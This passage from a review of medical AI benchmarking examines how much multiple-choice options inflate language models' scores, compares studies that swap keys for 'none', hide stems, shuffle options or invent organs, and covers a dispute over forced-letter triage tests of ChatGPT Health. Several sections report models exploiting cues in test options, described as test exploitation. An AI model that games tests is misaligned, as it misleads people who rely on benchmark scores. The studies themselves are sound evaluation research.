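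Qwen 3.5 9B, a general-purpose model, had the third-largest loss, 36.8 points. It used its reasoning mode in the multiple-choice run. Its multiple-choice score fell by about 3 points with that mode off, so a difference in reasoning could explain some of its loss too.

The gap between small and large models also widened without options. The larger model of each pair led by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without, and the lead grew in all six pairs. Blind guessing alone predicts almost exactly this result. With four options, the guessing formula increases any difference between two scores by a third, so a lead of 10.1 points becomes 13.5. The wider gap therefore doesn't show that small models depend more on the options for their reasoning. Nananukul and Kejriwal's practical warning still holds, because a small model does look closer to a large one in multiple choice than it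 really is.

### Rebuilding a question from its options

Models may also do well because they saw the questions during training. To check for this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four options and asked it to write the question that went with them. An LLM judge then decided whether the new question tested the same thing as the original. The judge found a match for 26.8% of the questions with Qwen 3.7 Plus, 25.9% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 9.3% with Llama 3.1 8B.

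A model could reconstruct a question from memory, but it could also infer it from the options. For example, "pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, pneumothorax, pericarditis" suggests a patient with breathlessness and chest pain. Nananukul and Kejriwal's checks support the second explanation. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rate 120 successful reconstructions twice, independently. Both ratings classed 107 of them as guessable from the options and standard textbook knowledge, and neither identified a distinctive detail copied from the original. The lack of copied details is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models were told not to invent patient details.

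In another, more convincing check for memorisation, each model received the first half of each of 180 questions and had to complete it word for word. Naming the source should help a model that has memorised the question, but the completions were no closer to the original when the source was named. Only 10 of the 2,160 completions with the source named were nearly verbatim.

With options, models scored 88.4% on the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% on the rest. Without options, they scored 62.9% and 48.4%. But a question about a famous textbook association is easier both to answer and to rebuild, which could explain these gaps. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could rebuild it were no more likely to answer it correctly (the odds ratio was 1.07, where 1 means no relationship). The reconstruction test is therefore weak evidence of memorisation,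 but better evidence that the options often reveal what a question is about, at least to strong models.

### FreeMedQA and the human comparison

Singh and colleagues built FreeMedQA from questions that each have a multiple-choice and a free-response version. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, whose scores were an average of 39.4 points lower without options. People's scores were 22.3 points lower.

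The human figure offers some control for bad questions. If the people answered a fair sample of the same set, any question with no definite answer would have lowered their scores as well as the models'. The 17 points that the models lost beyond the human figure would then need another explanation, such as weaker recall. However, all three models are now old. The best model in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison lost 23.9 points, close to the human figure in FreeMedQA, although the questions and the marking were different.

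Singh's team also hid more and more of the stem. With the whole stem hidden, the models still scored an average of 6.7 points above chance in multiple choice, and GPT-4o scored 37.3%, which is 12 points above chance. Their free-text answers were almost never right, as expected without any information about the patient. The options alone must therefore carry some information about which one is correct. Subtracting those 12 points from the 39 would be a mistake, because a model that is given the case may be able to answer correctly without such clues.

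### ROUNDS and the spread between question sets

For ROUNDS, Fang and colleagues used 1,035 cases from five sets. They sent each case to the model in pieces over several turns and asked for the diagnosis at the end, either with options or without. Seven models averaged 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. Two of the sets cover skin conditions and come from CRAFT-MD, a test built around simulated conversations with patients. One, Derm-Public, draws on public teaching material, and dermatologists wrote the cases in the other, Derm-Private.

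The table compares the average scores with those from Nananukul and Kejriwal.

| Question set | Nananukul and Kejriwal: with → without options | Fall (points) | Fang and colleagues: with → without options | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0% → 59.3% | 28.7 | 73.7% → 55.8% | 17.9 |
| MedBullets | 78.0% → 49.6% | 28.4 | 63.1% → 39.3% | 23.8 |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% → 40.7% | 35.6 | 85.7% → 71.6% | 14.1 |
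| Derm-Public | not tested | | 79.7% → 44.3% | 35.4 |
| Derm-Private | not tested | | 86.9% → 62.2% | 24.7 |

MedMCQA produced the largest fall for Nananukul and Kejriwal and the smallest for Fang's team, probably because they used different questions. Fang's team took 174 MedMCQA questions that ask for a diagnosis, which roughly filters for questions that can be converted to open-ended form. Nananukul and Kejriwal used all 1,000 questions in their sample, including the one about the "true statement" on a molar. Without the options, a model can't tell which true statement the examiner had in mind, however much medicine it knows.

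The drop on Derm-Public is harder to explain. Without options, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 79% to 25% on Derm-Public, but by only 17 points on MedQA. Many rashes sound alike in a written description, so a short list of options may help more than usual by removing close look-alikes, but nobody has tested this. Even GPT-5-mini, which got every Derm-Private case right with options, scored 84.8% without them.

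The true loss in ROUNDS is probably more than 20 points, because the ban on explanations held down the multiple-choice scores. MedGemma 27B, for instance, got 75.3% on MedQA with options, against 92.0% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test. The open-ended scores may also be too high. Two physicians who reviewed a sample confirmed only 69% of the answers the judge had accepted.

### When models do better without options

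Cocchieri and colleagues tested eleven models on the 3,154 questions left after their screening and sampling. Averaged over the three question sets, the five large models lost between 2.5 and 4.8 points without options, while all six small models gained, from 5.0 points for Llama 3 8B to 11.9 for Gemma 3 4B. The gains came mostly from MedQA, where Gemma rose from 52.5% to 67.5%, and from MMLU. On MedMCQA, three of the six small models did slightly worse without options.

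Cocchieri's team thinks distractors interfere with small models' reasoning, which would be negative cueing on a large scale. This is possible. If the gains are real, the option lists must be changing what these models conclude about the patient. Trouble with letters is not the cause, because the small models scored even lower when they had to write out their chosen option instead of giving its letter.

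Generous marking could also produce gains like these. One LLM judge saw all the options and picked whichever best matched the free-text answer. If none matched, a second judge decided whether the answer was a valid alternative. Wrong multiple-choice answers got no such second review. On the question about the nails, for example, GPT-5-mini guessed iron deficiency without a photograph and got credit, although none of the four options had anything to do with iron.

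The second judge marked at most 10% of the answers on any question set, so it cannot have added more than 10 points. That could explain the smaller gains, but not Gemma's 15 points on MedQA. Marking alone could explain Gemma's gain only if the first judge had also accepted wrong answers. Human reviewers agreed with the first judge on 95.5% of a sample, so at least some of Gemma's improvement is probably real.

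The same limits help explain why GPT-OSS-20B's open-ended MedQA score was 22 points higher here than in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison. Screening can explain only about one of those points, because it removed 14 MedQA questions. The second judge can explain up to 10. The remaining 11 or more must come from the clearer wording, the first judge being able to see the options, and any difference in how much the model reasoned, none of which concerns how much medicine the model knows.

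### What the 31-point fall can mean

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options, either by eliminating implausible ones or by recognising the right one. That ability surely explains some of the 31.3-point fall they found, but at least five other things could have contributed.

The effect of blind guessing is the easiest to estimate. The guessing formula lowers the multiple-choice score from 82.3% to 76.4%, so guessing accounts for about 6 points of the drop and leaves about 25 unexplained. The share that guessing could explain varies a lot by model. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, lost 32.6 points, of which guessing could explain 12. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest, lost 23.9, of which guessing could explain 3. With the correction, both models' losses are nearly the same, at about 20 points each.

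Questions without a single answer are probably the next largest known cause, since Nananukul and Kejriwal did not filter out questions that could not be converted to open-ended form. At GPT-4.1's rejection rates, about 300 of their 2,576 questions would be unconvertible, nearly all from MedMCQA. If the models got all of these wrong without options, that would account for 9 points of the fall. If questions from MedQA and MedBullets are unconvertible as often as Mee's were, the limit rises to about 24 points. The true figure must be lower in either case, because models sometimes give the keyed answer anyway. This effect also overlaps with guessing, so the two cannot be added together.

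Some open-ended answers are correct but more or less detailed than the key, or name an equally good alternative. In one MedQA question on treating itchy eyes, GPT-5-mini recommended olopatadine drops. Cocchieri's judge matched this to the option ketotifen, a different drug that works in much the same way. A judge comparing olopatadine with a key of ketotifen could reasonably reject it. Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge was given only the key, not the distractors, so it could not check whether an answer was closer to the key than to the other options. Asking for a ranked list of diagnoses reduces this problem, since the model can give both the alternative and the keyed answer.

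The evidence on strict marking is mixed. Nananukul and Kejriwal's outside reviewer, a veterinarian, agreed with all 25 of the judge's rejections in a sample. This suggests that the judge applied its rules properly, but the rules may still have been unfair to sensible answers that differed from the key. Marking can change scores by this much. GPT-5-mini scored 50.0% when Fang and colleagues marked its answers by matching text, and the same answers scored 75.9% when they added an LLM judge for the unmatched ones.

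Shorter reasoning is another possible cause, and a large one for MedGemma and Qwen 3.5 9B if the token counts accurately reflect the length of their reasoning.

The remaining difference is the one that matters clinically. It comes from diagnoses that a model can recognise or reach by elimination but does not think of unaided. Fang's team has some direct evidence of this. In one experiment, they told three models that clinicians disagreed between two diagnoses, one correct and one wrong, without saying how many supported each. Accuracy was higher than without any advice, by about 10 points for GPT-5-mini, 4 for Qwen3-4B and 20 for Med42-8B. The advice contained no new findings about the patient, so seeing the right name must have helped, although some of the gain could be luck because the models had only two names to choose from.

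The students' losses of 14 to 21 points give a rough idea of how much recognition and elimination help, since researchers had mostly chosen those questions to work in both formats. Some of the loss, though, came from no longer being able to guess among the options. If current models resemble people, perhaps half of their 31-point fall reflects recognition and elimination, and the rest comes from guessing, questions that don't work without options, and marking. Nananukul and Kejriwal have published every answer and verdict, so a few clinicians could improve this estimate without new experiments by removing the unsuitable questions, re-marking a sample of the rejected answers, and recalculating the fall.

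## Checking whether a model answers from the options instead of the case

Comparing a model's multiple-choice and open-ended scores shows how much the options help it, but not how it uses them. To learn more, testers can change one thing in a multiple-choice question, predict how a test-taker who reasons from the case would respond, and check whether the model responds that way. An unexpected answer can mean that the model took a shortcut or that the change made the question flawed.

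### Replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers"

For the woman with the swollen calf, the tester replaces pulmonary embolism with "None of the other answers" and leaves pneumonia, pneumothorax and pericarditis. A test-taker who has worked out that she has an embolism will choose the new option. One who picks the most familiar-looking diagnosis will probably choose pneumonia.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made this change to 100 MedQA questions. A clinician kept the 68 in which the new option was correct. Six models answered both versions of those questions, reasoning step by step.

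| Model | Original | Altered | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi's team argues that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should score the same on both. On this view, a lower score suggests that the model was matching familiar patterns.

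Most of these drops are too large to be chance, even with only 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1's is less certain because it lost a net six questions. If it lost six and gained none, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 3% of the time. If it lost seven and gained one, the probability would be 7%. The published confidence intervals can't resolve this uncertainty because their limits are all multiples of 1/74 instead of 1/68, which suggests a calculation error.

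It is harder to infer pattern matching from the falls in accuracy. The original question only requires the test-taker to choose the option that fits best, while the altered one requires it to decide that nothing on the list fits well enough. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposed that models pick whichever option is least wrong, and found that most models at the time consistently failed to choose "None of the above". A model that works this way could fail the altered question without having memorised anything, because it would be following the usual exam rule that the answer is on the list.

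Questions that ask for the "best" or "most appropriate" step cause more trouble. In Bedi and colleagues' published example, the correct answer was "Reassurance". Once that is removed, a harmless but unnecessary blood test could be the best remaining choice or simply wrong, depending on how strictly one reads "appropriate". Only one clinician screened the 100 questions for such cases, rejecting 32. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. People may well find these questions harder too. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) describes similar patterns in humans and language models.

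The new option was also the correct answer in all 68 altered questions. A model that always chose it would score 100%, and one that had learned to avoid it would do badly, regardless of their medical knowledge. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) found a real example in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*. MediPhi, a small medical model, scored 33.5% on a set of Polish questions before the swap and 61.0% after it. The second score was higher than the 52.8% of Qwen3.5-122B, the strongest model in the study. On the English version of the exam, MediPhi fell from 63.5% to 20.1%. Lasik's group concluded that it was overfitted to the "none" option in Polish.

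The wording of a catch-all option can affect how often a model chooses it. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), GPT-3.5 answered a set of school maths problems for which the catch-all was always correct. It chose that option 32% of the time when the wording was "None of the above" and 17% when it was "Something else".

A fairer design also puts the new option in questions where it is wrong. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, did this on general question sets. In four-option questions, "none" replaced the correct answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none" in 58% of the questions where it was correct and in only about 6% of the others. The model too often failed to reject the listed answers, and Bedi and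 colleagues' design could not have distinguished this from a general tendency to avoid "none".

The reasoning models' smaller losses in the table could mean that they check each option more carefully, but they may also be more likely to treat a question as a trick. When Raman's team showed models the options without the question, reasoning models chose "none" 56% of the time and other models 30%. "None" was correct in 25% of cases. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the item as a trick question.

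### The same check on newer models

Later results vary widely. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, May 2026) removed the correct choice from 500 MedQA questions, and five leading models still selected an answer 55% to 81% of the time. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 100 MedQA questions. When a "none" option replaced the correct choice, they picked a wrong answer only 6% to 18% of the time. They had already missed 4% to 8% of the original questions, so the swap raised their error rates by 2 to 10 points.

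The instructions probably explain much of this gap. Afrasyab's prompt warned that one option might indicate that the answer was not listed. Handler's team found that safety-oriented prompts reduced errors in all five models, but many errors remained. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the correct answer to some questions was "I don't know or cannot answer." GPT-4o chose it for 3.7% of those questions with an ordinary prompt, and for 44% to 52% with prompts that warned about unanswerable questions.

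Afrasyab's warning may even have led Gemini to choose the answer scored as correct when that answer was questionable. He used the first 100 questions in the test set without screening them. If about a third were unsuitable for the swap, as in Bedi's sample, a clinician would have questioned at least 26 of Gemini's 94 correct choices.

A much newer model still has this weakness when it is given no warning. *Jev in Medicine* reports that GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of questions correctly when the right answer was listed, but chose "None of the above" for only 73.9% of the 115 questions where that was correct.

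The decision models that Freyer and colleagues tested have a similar problem. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the swap on 2,382 clinical questions with 23 models and model versions, none of which could reason before answering. Accuracy fell for 21 of them. The latest version of Jev, the best-known decision model, fell from 77.7% to 66.3%, and Google's Gemma 4 31B fell from 82.3% to 65.9%. Jev detected that the correct answer was missing in only 71% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

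Current models still tend to choose from the listed options even when all of them are wrong, unless told not to. This matters outside exams because a doctor who asks a model to choose between two wrong diagnoses needs a response that rejects both.

### Looking for elimination

The swap is a poor way to detect elimination, because a test-taker who rules out the three other diagnoses can correctly choose "None of the other answers" without thinking of an embolism. The invented model from the earlier probability example would also pass, even though it diagnosed A and the correct diagnosis was C. It gave conditions D, E and F a combined probability of only 0.10, so it would reject all three.

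Asking a model why it rejects each option can help show whether it answers by elimination. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) did this with 108 questions from the MIR, the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training. The share of correct answers that came with a wrong reason for rejecting a distractor was 13% for Gemma 3 27B, 15% for MedGemma 27B, 19% for Qwen3 14B and 38% for Qwen3 8B. The models were just as confident in these answers as in those with sound reasons, so their confidence could not be used to tell the two apart.

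Asking for reasons also changed the answers. Three of the models became 4 to 5 points less accurate, and Gemma's score fell from 77% to 62%. The reasons a model gives may therefore be poor evidence of how it chooses when it only has to give a letter.

Another approach is to weaken the distractors. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes tests in which models answered questions about medical images without seeing the images. When the testers replaced one distractor with "Unknown", accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points. An honest test-taker would often have chosen "Unknown" and scored lower, but the models apparently ignored it and chose among the other options. The rise is consistent with elimination, but also with blind guessing, which would add 5 points when five options become four and about 8 when four become three.

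Replacing the distractors with irrelevant options from other questions lowered accuracy, even though irrelevant options should be easier to eliminate. The original distractors may have contained clues to what the missing picture showed, or the models may have memorized the original set of options.

### Inventing the medicine

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) uses a fictional organ, the Glianorex, to separate medical knowledge from skill at taking tests, because a model can't have learned the anatomy of an organ that doesn't exist. A physician wrote a short account of the organ's discovery, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option questions from its sections. GPT-4 Turbo produced 264 questions and Claude 224,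 and each model translated its questions into French.

The questions were about an organ that none of the test-takers had heard of, and they never saw the textbooks, so anyone without a shortcut should score about 25%. Two physicians each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions. The language models averaged 63.8%, which the guessing formula converts to knowing 52% of the answers.

The models can't have memorised these questions, but they may have been able to guess the answers from the options alone. Griot and colleagues checked this by showing another model, DeepSeek-V3, only the options. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% when it saw the whole question, so it kept nearly half of its lead over chance. The options it chose did not differ significantly in length from the rest, so it was not just choosing the longest one.

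The model's written reasoning gives some idea of what it did instead. In one case, it argued that highly specific answers are often correct in exams when the other choices are generic. In another, it chose the option that looked most deliberately constructed. A language model that writes questions from a textbook can take the correct answer from the text but has to make up the wrong ones, which may be vaguer. This would make machine-written questions easier to answer from the options alone than real exam questions. GPT-4o's lower score on FreeMedQA with the stem hidden fits this, although the comparison is loose because both the model and the test are different.

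Some of the remaining lead may come from sound reasoning. If a question describes an autoimmune disease of the Glianorex, a drug that suppresses the immune system is a sensible guess, and a doctor facing a new disease would reason similarly. DeepSeek-V3 often drew on real diseases in this way, though it was frequently wrong. It also made up facts, such as which scan was best for a fictional disease. Telling it to think step by step barely changed its score (70.3%).

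The physicians' 27% is a weak estimate of how well people could do, because they reported that the unfamiliar terms and the many recall questions led them to guess. A determined exam-taker who looked for clues in the wording might have scored higher.

Models that did better on MedQA tended to do better on the Glianorex questions, with MedQA scores accounting for about 60% of the variation in Glianorex scores. Griot's team suggests that better pattern recognition may explain part of the progress on medical benchmarks. But more capable models are usually better at most tasks, including guessing, so the correlation does not show how much of a MedQA score depends on test-taking tricks.

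A fairer version of the test lets the model decline to answer. *Jev in Medicine* includes 100 questions about fictional organs that offer both "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". Jev chose the second option, which is correct, 10 times, "None of the above" 38 times, and one of the ordinary answers 52 times. Across all 162 questions in the set where "I don't know" was the correct answer, GPT-6 Sol chose it for only 8.6%, even when it could reason first. Neither model had been warned about these questions, so some of their answers may only reflect a habit of answering every exam question.

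### Showing the options without the question

Hiding the question can also be used as a check on real exams. If the options contain no clues to the answer, test-takers who see only the options should score at chance. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tried this on general question sets in 2024. According to Lasik and colleagues' summary, models beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by as much as 33 points. Memorisation could not fully explain this. The models also compared the options with each other and sometimes inferred the hidden question.

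Those models had to answer immediately. Raman and colleagues let 27 models reason about the options first, on 15 question sets including MedMCQA. Every reasoning model outscored the best ordinary model, and Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above chance. Adding more options did not solve the problem. Reasoning models exploited a ten-option test more successfully than ordinary models exploited a four-option one, even after adjusting for the number of options.

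A high score on this check can still come from real knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) finds that models that see only the options often reason beyond simple cues. Guessing the missing question, as in Nananukul and Kejriwal's reconstruction test, takes some medical knowledge. The check is therefore better for finding questions that can be answered without the case than for proving that a model relies on simple cues. A tester could run it several times with the options in different orders and drop any question that several models keep getting right.

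Hiding only the vignette can give misleading results. Afrasyab hid the vignettes and added an option for insufficient information. By this measure, the models wrongly committed to an answer on 10% to 20% of MedQA questions but 86% to 92% of MedMCQA questions. Most MedMCQA questions are complete without a vignette, so answering them was reasonable.

Raman's team also tried showing the options late. The model first reasons about the question and answers it, then sees the options and has to pick one without further reasoning. It can still match its answer to the nearest option, but it can't work backwards from the list. Scores from this procedure tracked free-text performance well, whereas models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher than in free text when they saw the options from the start. The true gap is probably smaller, because a simple program marked the free-text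 answers and may have rejected some correct ones. Also, reasoning can't be turned off in most reasoning models, so they can start reasoning again once the options appear.

### Shuffling the options

If the tester moves the correct answer, pulmonary embolism, from B to D, a model that reasons from the case should switch its answer to D. A model that favours a letter or position, or has memorised "B" as the answer, will not switch.

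Shuffling hardly changes average accuracy in current models. In Afrasyab's test, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the same after shuffling, Grok 4.3 lost one point and GPT-5.5 gained four. With 300 questions, no model's score changed by more than 0.7 points.

Individual answers are less stable than overall accuracy when the options are reordered. Du and colleagues reordered the options in 15 medical datasets and found that 10.3% of Qwen 3.8 27B's answers changed, while its accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. For Baichuan-M3, a large medical model, 16.6% of the answers changed and accuracy rose by 1.4 points. Newly correct answers largely offset newly wrong ones, and some answers moved from one wrong option to another. Because the models gave their answers as probabilities rather than randomly sampled text, the new order probably caused most of the changes. A tester should report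 the share of changed answers as well as the change in accuracy.

The prompt can also bias a model towards one letter. An older version of the Polish benchmark showed models a sample reply with B as the answer. Lasik's group removed the sample and restricted models to valid answers, and Meditron3-70B's average rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. They attribute such gains to reduced bias, but bias alone can't explain this one. With the old prompt, the model scored 2.6% on one English exam, where always answering B would have earned roughly 20%. The old marking program must therefore have failed to read most of its replies.

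A model that uses shortcuts other than an option's position can easily pass this check, because options that look specific, familiar or easy to eliminate look that way anywhere in the list.

### Restructuring the questions

Lasik and colleagues collected 38,431 questions from final and specialist exams for Polish doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, and altered 26,077 of them. They replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct", turned some questions into open-ended ones, and split up questions whose options combined several answers. They then tested 21 models.

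In one question about chemotherapy, the test-taker judges three statements. The options are "1, 2", "all of the above", "1, 3", "2 only" and "3 only", and the correct answer is "1, 2". Someone who knows that statement 1 is true and statement 3 is false can pick it without knowing anything about statement 2. In the altered version, the model has to list every true statement itself. Lasik's group also deleted options such as "answers A and B are correct" from other questions and asked for every correct option instead.

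The table shows how Qwen3.5-122B did on the Polish final exam for doctors. Each row compares the same questions before and after the change.

| Change | Original | Altered | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the true statements | 84.0% | 62.8% | 21.2 |
| Select every correct option | 82.5% | 55.3% | 27.2 |
| Replace the key with "None of the answers is correct" | 88.3% | 52.8% | 35.5 |

Across all the exams, it lost an average of 28 points in English and 31 in Polish. It averaged 63.1% on the open-ended questions, which an LLM judge marked.

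Lasik's group concludes that standard multiple-choice scores do not reliably reflect medical competence. The alterations remove some shortcuts, but they also make the questions harder for humans as well as models. A blind guesser has a one-in-five chance on the original chemotherapy question and a one-in-seven chance on the altered version, and exact matching gives no credit for partial knowledge. Without human scores on the altered questions, it is impossible to tell how much of the 31-point loss is specific to models.

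Some of the largest drops in score seem to come from formatting failures. When Gemma 3 12B had to list true statements, its score dropped from 57.7% to 2.6% on the Polish version of the doctors' exam, but only from 63.0% to 41.3% on the English version. The model could judge the statements in English and pass the ordinary exam in Polish, so a loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain its near-zero score. Lasik and colleagues mention that some models produced long, meaningless numbers when their output was restricted to digits.

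Another weakness is that Lasik's group selected its "none" questions by searching for set phrases, whereas a clinician checked every one of Bedi's. If that clinician's rejection rate applied to Lasik's questions, about a third of them would have no clearly correct answer.

Memorised questions probably don't explain the falls. The researchers estimated how many questions each model had seen in training, and the estimates were generally no lower for the spring 2026 exams than for those from 2015. Since the 2026 exams were too recent to have been in the training data, the estimates are probably mostly noise.

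### Which check detects which shortcut

The last column gives the control that each check needs before a tester blames the model.

| Check | Shortcut it can detect | Shortcut it can miss | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the key with "None of the other answers" | Picking the least bad option on the list | Elimination | Use the same option as a distractor in other questions, and have clinicians screen the changes |
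| Ask why each option is wrong | Elimination for false reasons | Any cue the model does not mention | Compare accuracy with and without the request for reasons |
| Invent the medicine | Exam technique and clues in the wording | Memorised exam questions | Run the same questions with only the options showing |
| Hide the question | Clues within the options | Elimination that depends on the case | Repeat with the options in several orders |
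| Show the options only after the model has answered | Working backwards from the options | Matching a vague answer to the nearest option | Stop the model from reasoning again |
| Shuffle the options | Preference for a letter or position, or a memorised letter | Anything that depends on an option's text | Run the original order twice |
| Break up combined options | Finding the key from partial knowledge | A memorised list of true statements | Test people on both versions, and check that the marking program can read the replies |

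## The dispute over forced-choice tests of AI triage

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The options in a triage question are levels of urgency, which are harder to remove completely from a test than a list of diagnoses. If a model advises someone in its own words to see a doctor today, a judge whose instructions list the levels still has to assign that advice to one of them before it can be scored. In 2026, researchers disagreed about how much requiring ChatGPT to answer with a letter, rather than having a judge classify its free-text answer, had affected a widely reported finding about it.

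### A test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Between 9 and 11 January, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues collected 960 responses from it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. They sent each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex and sometimes added a friend's opinion ("it's nothing serious") or an obstacle such as limited insurance.

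Each prompt ended with four levels:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: book an appointment within a few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: get emergency care immediately

ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message, explain its view in at most 150 words, pick one letter and state its confidence. It had to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

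Three physicians decided the correct levels. Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half had two neighbouring ones, such as C and D for a swollen calf after a long journey. On the vignettes with one correct level, ChatGPT Health chose it in 93% of responses at level B and 77% at level C, but only 35% at level A and 48% at level D, the emergency level. In the other 51.6% of level D responses it chose C, which is under-triage, a recommendation less urgent than the case requires.

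### The four vignettes behind the 51.6%

The figure represents 33 failures in 64 responses to four vignettes: an asthma attack and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without measurements. The two asthma vignettes accounted for 28 of the failures.

Sixteen variants of one case are not sixteen independent tests, especially as race, sex, friends' opinions and obstacles had no significant effect on under-triage in this study. The four vignettes' failure rates range from 0% to 94%, and an ordinary confidence interval calculated from them would span 0% to 100%. They are therefore almost useless for estimating how often ChatGPT Health under-triages emergencies in general.

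Ramaswamy's group also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta) and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Adding these to the 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. They suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. That is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from one asthma patient.

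The asthma failures are harder to dismiss than the overall rate. The patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, his oxygen was low and carbon dioxide was starting to build up in his blood. ChatGPT Health mentioned the carbon dioxide but described it as reassuring that he was "still speaking in full sentences", and recommended prompt evaluation instead of emergency care. Its explanation supported the same level of care as its letter answer, C, so the letter was not hiding better advice.

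### Objections from a referee and from OpenAI

Before the paper was published, an anonymous referee objected to making the model choose a letter. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the referee suggested letting the model answer freely and mapping its answers to the four triage levels, because the model might hedge more if allowed to. The referee also worried that a major claim rested on so few emergency vignettes.

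Ramaswamy's group did not run the free-text test. They replied that requiring a letter as the answer made the results reproducible and left less to subjective interpretation. They also added a limitation to the paper, acknowledging that open-ended answers might contain "hedged, multicontingency advice". They conceded that the small number of emergencies made the rate imprecise, but maintained that the failures were unambiguous and dangerous. They do not seem to have published a reply to the later replications.

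They also argued that the vignettes were a best case, because a system that fails with clean, complete information is unlikely to do better with the patchy accounts that real patients give. OpenAI objected that real patients do not stop after one message. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection" of real-world performance. Medical Economics reported the company's view that the service is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the two arguments are compatible. Triage is harder when facts are missing and easier when the system can ask for them, and a test with one message per patient cannot show which effect is larger.

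### One asthma case with and without letters

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reported two studies of the format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead.

The earlier study used 17 new scenarios to compare Ramaswamy's exam-style prompt with plain patient messages. Five models averaged 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% with the plain messages. The study then tested one asthma case, changing only the form of the answer and running each version 25 times.

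| Model | Emergency care with a forced letter | Emergency care in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The other restrictions mattered much less. On a small set of asthma and ketoacidosis prompts, GPT-5.2 got 5 of 10 right with forced choice, whether or not the researchers also banned questions, banned outside information or limited the length. It got all 10 right in free text.

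This effect is huge, but it comes from a single case, and the models that failed it were not consistently the weaker ones. When Fraile Navarro's team put the asthma case into realistic patient wording but still required a letter answer, Claude Opus 4.6 missed the emergency in all five runs. The team also gave two models Ramaswamy's symptom-only asthma and ketoacidosis prompts, in all 16 variants. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care all 32 times, and Opus chose it 16 times. Most of Opus's failures came when the message included a friend's opinion. Requiring a letter answer can therefore hide a correct judgement, but which model it affects seems to depend on the details of the case.

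### The original vignettes in four formats

The later study tested six models on all 60 of Ramaswamy's vignettes, using only the baseline variant of each. The researchers rewrote each vignette as an ordinary patient's message without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites and found that eight had changed the urgency or content, so the team replaced those. Each model then answered both wordings, with a letter and in free text. The table gives the share of answers within the accepted levels.

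| Wording | One letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's message | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Free text did worse this time. With the original wording, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, but with the patient's message, forced-letter answers scored 5.7 points higher, or between three and four vignettes out of 60. The comparison of letters with free text is imperfect because the original prompt asked for an explanation as well as a letter, while the patient's message with a forced letter allowed no explanation.

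All four scores are less impressive than they look. C counts as a correct answer for 38 of the 60 vignettes, so a model that always answered C would score 63%.

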